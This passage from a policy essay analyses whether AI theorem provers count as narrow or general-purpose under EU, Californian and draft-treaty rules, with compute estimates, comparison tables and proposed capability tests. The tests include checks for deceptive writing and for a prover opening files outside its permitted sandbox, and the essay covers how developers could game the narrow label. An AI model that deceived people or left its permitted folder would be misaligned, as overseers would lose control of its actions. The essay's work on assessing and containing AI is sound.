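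In one of the Commission's examples, a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a model for transcribing speech. The model meets the compute and language criteria, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. Other examples include models that generate speech, sharpen images, forecast weather or write music. Although a developer trained each model "specifically" for its task, the exception depends on the model's abilities rather than the developer's intent.

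These examples give little guidance on theorem provers. Turning speech into text is plainly one task, but a prover may write proofs, repair broken ones and check properties of software. The guidelines don't explain how to count these tasks or how many would make a "wide range". They also don't specify whether an assessor should test a specialised model as released or after some effort to bring out hidden abilities. That choice could change the classification of a model like Goedel-Prover-V2, which regained its ability to use tools after training on 100 examples. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future.

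Developers who publish their weights have another reason not to rely on written limits on use. The AI Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, but the Commission requires their licences to allow use with almost no restrictions. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms for dangerous applications but rejects licences that permit only research or non-commercial use. If a developer tried to make a theorem prover look narrower by licensing it only for mathematics, the licence would probably fail this requirement too, and the developer would lose the exemption.

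Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the technical authority approve special treatment for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, AI safety tests and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. Special treatment can mean permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or a presumption of approval for smaller runs. Either the United States or China could veto an approval.

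Mathematics isn't on the list, so a company that wanted to train a large prover would have to persuade the Director-General that proving theorems is safe. The exception would be based on the system's stated purpose, which is usually the easiest part of a deployment wrapper to fake. The draft reduces this problem for runs above 10²² FLOP. The company would have to hand over its training code and give officials access to its data, so they could see whether the data were really about mathematics. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

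Article VIII, which restricts research, draws a similar line. It permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". It restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose systems. Mathematics is again missing from the examples, although the article mentions scientific discovery.

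Research on theorem provers could be either permitted or restricted. A way to learn more from each proof that Lean rejects would improve a prover, but it might also help a general model learn to program, since software tests give a similar pass-or-fail result. Scher and colleagues' notes on the article extend the ban to algorithms for running a model as well as for training it, so a better harness for searching through proofs might also be restricted. A division of the technical authority would decide such cases.

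The table summarises where each of the four definitions appears in these texts, along with tests of ability.

| | EU | SB 53 | Interim report | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training distribution** | Broad data support the presumption | Required: a broad data set | Lineage decides for specialised models | Not used |
| **Objective** | Not decisive | Required: design for generality | Not used | Not used |
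| **Action space and affordances** | Language, image or video output | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| **Deployment wrapper** | Does not change a model's classification | Developers must report intended uses and restrictions, which don't affect classification | Not used | Exceptions by application |
| **Ability** | Decisive | Required: adaptability | Range of tasks, including after adaptation | Compute stands in for it; officials can pause a run that shows worrying abilities |

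### Who is responsible for a modified model

Developers of provers often start from another company's model, so a law has to specify which company is responsible for the result. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

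If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to cross it.

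The one-third rule depends on how much a model is changed, not on whether the change broadens or narrows it. One company could use half as much compute as the original developer to add chemistry to a model's abilities, while another could use the same amount to turn the model into one that can only prove theorems. Both would exceed the threshold, but the second could then argue that its model falls under the exception for narrow tasks.

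The rule doesn't apply to developers that specialise their own models. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two provers with identical weights could therefore have different legal statuses, depending on whether the base model's developer or another company did the last stage of training.

SB 53 is less clear about companies that fine-tune another developer's model. A model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations. The most natural reading is that lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, though a court could read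 the law differently.

Scher and colleagues apply their lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. They count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could prevent large modifications.

### A Lean prover fine-tuned from DeepSeek-V3

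Suppose a company with no connection to DeepSeek downloads DeepSeek-V3, trains it further on Lean proofs, and sells access to the resulting prover in Europe and California. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

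Scher and colleagues give a similar figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result depends heavily on *P*. The European Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters, but it offers its formula for models that use all their weights at every step. Setting *P* to 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. The smaller figure is the better estimate because the Commission's more general method counts the operations that training actually performs.

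Each token of further training takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so we can calculate how much training on Lean would bring the company to each threshold.

| Mark | Compute | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval | 10²² | 45 billion |
| EU: fallback if the original compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 150 billion |
| MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 10²³ | 450 billion |
| EU: one third of DeepSeek-V3's compute | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 trillion |
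| SB 53: frontier model, including the original training | 10²⁶ in total | about 440 trillion |

For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Goedel-Prover-V2 contained at most about 72 billion tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3 on that much text once would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1.5% of the EU's one-third threshold. The company would not become the provider of a general-purpose model under the Commission's indicative criterion.

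Reinforcement learning makes the EU calculation less certain. A prover may use compute to generate many failed proofs for each one that succeeds. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Failed attempts arguably contribute if they lower the chance of similar attempts, but not if the developers throw them away. Discarded attempts would still count towards the total for a model with systemic risk. The company would need an enormous number of attempts for this uncertainty to change the outcome.

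It is also unclear whether the prover is a general-purpose model. Its base model almost certainly is, since it used more than 30 times the indicative compute and can write text on many subjects. The prover can still write text, so its classification depends on whether it can competently do much besides mathematics. As long as the company stays below the one-third mark, the answer has little practical effect on it. If DeepSeek had done the same training, the Commission would treat the prover as part of DeepSeek-V3's lifecycle, and DeepSeek could hardly claim that specialisation had produced a separate, narrow model.

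California's law can be applied to the prover without judging how general it is. The original training and the fine-tuning together used about one thirtieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so the prover is not a frontier model and the frontier developer's duties don't apply. The design clause would matter only for a prover built on a much larger model.

Under the interim report's definition, the service is general-purpose because its model derives from a general-purpose one, regardless of how large the fine-tuning run was or what other abilities the prover retains. The definition would be harder to apply if the company had trained a model from scratch on proofs written by DeepSeek-V3, because "derived" could mean inheriting another model's weights or only learning from its output.

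The result under the draft treaty is less certain because it depends on the length of the examples. At 72 billion tokens, the run would be legal but would need approval from the inspectors, who could allow only training techniques on an approved list. That figure is an upper limit, however, and if the examples averaged less than about 25,000 tokens, a single pass over them would stay below 10²² FLOP and need no approval. In either case, the company would have to show that any new training method it had developed was not restricted research.

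The treaty could be stricter with a prover trained on much narrower data. Suppose the company instead used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a prover from scratch on only machine-generated Lean. The draft would ban that run unless the Director-General made an exception for mathematics, but would let the company fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on far more than proofs. This makes sense because Scher and colleagues want to stop large new training runs, and DeepSeek-V3's weights are already public.

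## The four definitions applied to the same systems, and ways to combine them

The result for each system depends on which version of a definition an assessor uses, so the table below applies one version of each. Training distribution covers the whole lineage. Objective means the reward used in the training stages that turned a model into a prover or, if nobody specialised the model, the rewards used to train the general model. Action space and affordances are those of the developers' own set-up or, for software that people install themselves, of an ordinary installation. The wrapper means the limits that an ordinary user can't remove. "Undetermined" means that the known facts aren't enough to decide.

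| System | Training distribution | Objective | Action space and affordances | Deployment wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Undetermined: code may fall outside the domain | Narrow: accepted proofs | Narrow: tactics that go only to Lean | Narrow: its developer runs it, for proofs |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | General: built on Qwen3 | Narrow: accepted proofs | Undetermined: users decide where its text goes | General: anyone can run the weights |
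| Seed-Prover 1.5 | General: one of its models began as Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Narrow: proofs and proof outlines | Undetermined: reach of its Python scripts unknown | Undetermined: terms of access not disclosed |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Undetermined: base model not named | Narrow: accepted proofs | General: files, shell and added tools | General: open weights, any coding task |
| AlphaProof Nexus | General: built on Gemini | General: Gemini's many tasks | Narrow: marked parts of one Lean file | Narrow: takes statements, returns proofs |
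| Numina-Lean-Agent | General: built on Claude | General: Claude's many tasks | General: files and commands | General: users can give it other work |
| MerLean-Prover | General: built on Claude | General: Claude's many tasks | Undetermined: writes Lean files, isolation unconfirmed | Narrow: fixed prompts and roles for proofs |
| EasyProver | General: built on Fable-5 | General: Fable-5's many tasks | Undetermined: a shell, but in a sandbox | Undetermined: public release unconfirmed |
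| Claude in the Riemann proof | General: a version of Claude | General: Claude's many tasks | Undetermined: tools unconfirmed | Undetermined: permissions unconfirmed |

### Where the definitions disagree

Five systems are narrow under one definition and general under another. Goedel-Prover-V2 is narrow only by objective, because its developers rewarded nothing but proofs. This classification ignores whatever Alibaba rewarded when it trained Qwen3, the model Goedel-Prover-V2 is built on. Including the rewards from all stages of training, as is done for data in the first column, would probably make the system general by objective too.

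Seed-Prover 1.5 is also narrow by objective. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the main prover was trained with the same reward on every kind of prompt, whether the prompt contained only the formal statement or added a prose sketch of the proof or a summary of earlier failures. The system is general by training distribution because it includes a helper model that writes prose proofs. An assessor who examined only the main prover would leave that entry undetermined, so the classification depends on which models count as part of the system.

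Mistral AI presented the first Leanstral as an alternative to provers that "act as wrappers around large generalist models". The company said in the same announcement that users can connect any tool that supports MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 solves 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Seed-Prover 1.5 solves about the same share, but similar mathematics scores do not help decide whether either system is narrow.

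AlphaProof Nexus is general if judged by what its main model learned, but narrow if judged by what that model can reach. The last two columns are relevant to whether this installation could send an email, while the first two are relevant to concerns about a stolen copy of Gemini.

MerLean-Prover has the weakest "narrow" in the table. It depends on Claude following prompts that give each copy one small job.

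### From a tactic chooser to a general agent in five steps

Suppose a company trains a prover from scratch on proofs that a program generated from the rules of logic. The prover can only choose tactics. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this common design as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Here the states are the goals still to prove, and the actions are tactics. Customers enter a Lean statement on a web page and get back a checked proof. This prover is narrow under all four definitions.

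The company then makes five changes, each of which could plausibly improve its mathematics.

1. **It replaces the model with one pretrained on general text and trains that model on proofs.** The new model has read textbooks and research papers, so it recognises more arguments. The system is now general by training distribution. It still sends Lean one tactic at a time, and customers see the same page.
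2. **It lets the model write whole Lean files.** The model can now state its own lemmas and organise a long proof around them. A Lean file can also run code, so the verdict on action space and affordances becomes undetermined until someone checks what the Lean process can reach.
3. **It adds a shell and a search tool.** The model can look up theorems and test a claim on small numbers before trying to prove it. The system is now general by action space and affordances, assuming the shell can reach the company's files and network.
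4. **It also rewards the model for ordinary software tasks.** The company hopes that repairing programs will teach the model to manage long projects and learn from error messages. The system is now general by objective. A mathematical gain is least certain at this step. The best harnesses run on models that are good at programming, but nobody has shown that rewards for programming made those models better at proofs.
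5. **It removes the mathematics-only interface.** Mathematicians want to discuss a proof as well as receive one. Those who worked with AlphaProof Nexus said that even failed attempts deepened their understanding of a problem, as The Decoder reports. The system is now general by deployment wrapper, and the company is selling a general coding agent that is unusually good at Lean.

| After step | Training distribution | Objective | Action space and affordances | Deployment wrapper |
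|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| 1. General pretraining | **General** | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| 2. Whole Lean files | General | Narrow | **Undetermined** | Narrow |
| 3. Shell and search | General | Narrow | **General** | Narrow |
| 4. Software rewards | General | **General** | General | Narrow |
| 5. Open interface | General | General | General | **General** |

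Suppose the share of benchmark problems the system solves rises from 40% to 52%, 60%, 66%, 69% and finally 71%. A company that saw these scores would regard each increase as a routine upgrade, and could not tell from them that the product had stopped being a specialist tool.

The effect of a step also depends on which steps came before it. A shell would have been useless to the original model, as it would be to AlphaGeometry's. After step 1 the model may be able to write many shell commands, but it has no way to run them. Step 3 lets it run them, so that step probably does more than any other to expand what the system can do outside mathematics. Opening the interface first would have had almost no effect, because the original model couldn't read a customer's question.

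A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could therefore approve all five changes. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would be safer.

### All four, any one, or a profile

An assessor who needs a single answer could classify a system as narrow only if it meets all four definitions, or if it meets at least one. If the verdicts are ranked from lowest to highest as general, undetermined and narrow, the first rule gives the lowest verdict in the system's row and the second gives the highest.

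If a system must meet all four definitions to count as narrow, eight of the nine systems are general and AlphaProof is undetermined. The system in the five-step example would lose the narrow label at step 1. If the purpose is to decide how closely to supervise the installation at Google DeepMind, the rule's clearest error is classifying AlphaProof Nexus as general. Gemini's broad training matters little there as long as the system can edit only part of one file in an isolated container. Developers also get no credit under this rule for isolating a general model, because the system still counts as general.

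If meeting any one definition is enough, six systems are narrow, only Numina-Lean-Agent is general, and EasyProver and the Claude system behind the Riemann proof remain undetermined. The imaginary prover would keep the narrow label until step 5. This rule makes worse errors, such as counting Goedel-Prover-V2 as narrow although anyone can download it and restore its ability to use tools with a little training. Leanstral would also count as narrow, although it runs shell commands and has found bugs in other people's software. MerLean-Prover would qualify because of its prompts, and Numina-Lean-Agent's developers could seek the label by writing similar ones.

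A simple calculation shows how far apart the two rules are. Suppose each definition wrongly classifies a general system as narrow one time in ten, and the errors are independent. Accepting any one definition would wrongly clear

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

of general systems, while requiring all four would clear only 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If each definition also wrongly rejects one truly narrow system in ten, the figures swap, and requiring all four would reject 34% of them. Real errors aren't independent, because a developer who wants the label will choose whichever definition is cheapest to satisfy. That makes accepting any one definition riskier than the calculation suggests.

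A graded profile records how narrow a system is in each respect instead of giving a single answer. It can also include properties that none of the four definitions covers, such as persistence, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list. A system is persistent if it runs for long periods without a reset, which gives it more time to drift from its design or carry out a long plan. AlphaProof Nexus is somewhat persistent because its sessions build on earlier notes.

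A profile doesn't classify systems, so it misclassifies none of the nine. Errors return when someone uses the profile to make a decision, especially by averaging its scores. Suppose an assessor scores a system's ability to cause harm and its access to the outside world from 0 to 1. A capable model that is completely isolated might score 0.9 and 0, and a mediocre model with partial access might score 0.45 and 0.45. Both average 0.45, but only the second can affect the outside world. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and about 0.2, which is more accurate if the first model really is isolated.

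The multiplication suggests a simpler rule: call a system narrow if its whole lineage is narrow or if its affordances are. This rule makes AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus narrow and Numina-Lean-Agent general. The other six stay undetermined, mostly because outsiders don't know what their code can access, so an assessor would need to ask for that information. A narrow label based on affordances would lapse when the affordances changed.

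Lawmakers also have reason to hesitate before writing any of these rules into a statute, because a poorly chosen term may be hard to change later. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* connects the choice of legal terms to the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of regulating a technology before its effects are clear. A profile is easier to revise, but developers can't tell from it in advance whether a law applies to them.

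### Published graded schemes

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity increases the more an agent has to divide a goal into subgoals and balance them. Generality ranges from a single speciality to every human cognitive task.

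They grade AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The table's grades for the two provers are based on analogy with those systems.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | AlphaProof | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Numina-Lean-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 or higher |

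AlphaProof gets a 2 for generality because it proves theorems in several branches of mathematics, which is more like mastering a family of board games than mastering one. Its goal complexity could arguably be 3, since tactics split a goal into smaller goals. The provers differ most clearly in efficacy and goal complexity, and not at all in autonomy. If Numina-Lean-Agent ran in a sealed container that released only checked proofs, its efficacy would fall to about 1, but its generality would stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that, for agents in general, tools and surroundings can greatly change the profile of a single underlying model, and they suggest reappraising agents regularly in each deployment.

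The grades for a Waymo self-driving car show why generality should have its own scale. The car scores lower than ChatGPT-3.5 on generality (2 versus 3) but higher on efficacy (4 versus 2). A law with looser rules for all systems with low generality would apply those rules to the car, even though it can run people over.

The efficacy scale fits software agents less well. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the world only through people. A prover that deletes files on its user's computer belongs in none of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude's tool use as mainly mediated, with some more direct influence. That is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes controls a browser, but less so for an agent that runs commands for 34 hours.

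They also mention a possible measure of impact called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. AlphaProof might score highly, because its tactics determine which goals it sees next. If so, it would have a large impact within a simulated environment, which is a 3 in their efficacy table, the same grade as the coding agent. An assessor would need to measure influence over things people care about to distinguish AlphaProof from the coding agent.

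In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). AlphaProof has high intelligence in mathematics and works independently once it has a statement, but its generality is low. Numina-Lean-Agent has a good deal of all three, but it doesn't match the best human experts in every field, which Aguirre requires for full AGI.

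Aguirre wants developers of systems that combine all three properties to face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. More limited systems could qualify for exemptions. If a low score on one property is enough for an exemption, this part of his proposal has the same weakness as accepting any one definition of "narrow". A developer could lower whichever property is easiest to change, for instance by adding a button that a person has to press before each action. His proposed regulatory tiers would reduce this problem.

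*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. AlphaProof fits that definition. But the chapter lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play different games, as general-purpose AI because it can adapt to various tasks. If a method that can learn many games is general, AlphaProof's method might be too, even though the trained prover is not. The chapter also has a category called "Tool AI", which combines general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed control. AlphaProof Nexus comes close to this, but its container and checking program don't guarantee control.

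Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) rates performance separately from generality. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" performance is about that of an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Each level applies to both narrow and general systems.

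AlphaProof is narrow under this scheme, but its level depends on the comparison group. It and a geometry program reached the silver-medal standard at the olympiad, which roughly the top quarter of contestants meet. That is Competent compared with contestants and probably Exceptional compared with all adults who have learned to write proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent is general and at least Emerging. Its perfect Putnam score isn't enough to rate it Competent, because that rating requires reaching the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks.

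Morris and colleagues designed their scheme to ignore three of the four definitions. They rate what a system has the potential to do, rather than how it works or how it is deployed, so neither narrow training nor a restrictive wrapper would make Claude narrow. They do treat autonomy and the user interface separately when they discuss risk.

Generality has only two values in their scheme, which gives little help with borderline provers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduced five grades of generality partly in response to this. Someone still has to decide how many tasks a prover must master to move up a grade.

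### Testing outside mathematics

Any of these classifications would be more convincing if somebody had tried the system on other work. For a Lean prover, such a test could include:

- questions about law, medicine and current software, with some that call for a fact and others that call for judgement;
- ordinary programming, including a search for planted bugs in code that has no connection to Lean;
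- function calls, with some items where the right response is to call nothing;
- persuasive or deceptive writing, scored by people who don't know which system wrote it;
- an invented game whose rules appear only in the prompt, to see whether the prover can learn something new;
- a false theorem with an option to report the fault;
- a harmless file outside the permitted folder, to see whether the prover finds and opens it.

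The invented game and the false theorem are included because Morris and colleagues stress learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also lean towards testing dangerous abilities, although publishing such tests could help malicious developers improve those abilities in their systems. An assessor could keep these tests private and run them in a sandbox.

General benchmarks can supply some of the material. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests of human intelligence to score AI systems in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. The separate scores are more useful here than the total because, if the ten areas counted equally, a system with full marks in one area and none elsewhere would get the same 10% total as a system with 10% in every area. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the "Levels of AGI", argues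 that existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities to fill the gaps, which an assessor could use to choose tasks far from mathematics.

An assessor should run the test on both the bare model and the finished system. If only the bare model succeeds, the safety comes from the wrapper or the affordances. If the finished system also succeeds, its wrapper doesn't confine it to mathematics.

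A clear success outside mathematics is much stronger evidence than a failure. Morris and colleagues can show that a system is *not* an AGI at a given level just by finding ordinary human tasks that it can't do adequately. Showing that a system is narrow is harder, because it requires ruling out abilities across tasks that nobody could list in full.

A prover may fail a task because of how the tester asked. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but say it may be only Competent in practice, because most people find it hard to write good prompts. AlphaProof is a more extreme case. It takes Lean goals as input, so a tester can't ask it an ordinary question about law, and its failure to answer one wouldn't show what its network had learned from code and mathematical text.

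Training can also hide an ability, as it did with function calling in Goedel-Prover-V2. The assessor should therefore test the prover as released, then with better prompts and tools, and finally after brief fine-tuning on the missing skill. A model that never had the skill could serve as a control.

A test can also miss an ability by chance. A prover that can complete a task in 1% of attempts has about a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Users routinely make that many attempts with provers, because Lean automatically checks which proofs are valid. The same approach would work for any harmful task with an automatic check, such as finding an input that crashes a program. For each failed task, the assessor should record the number of attempts, the prompts and tools, and the amount of fine-tuning, so that others can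 judge how hard the assessor tried to get the system to succeed.
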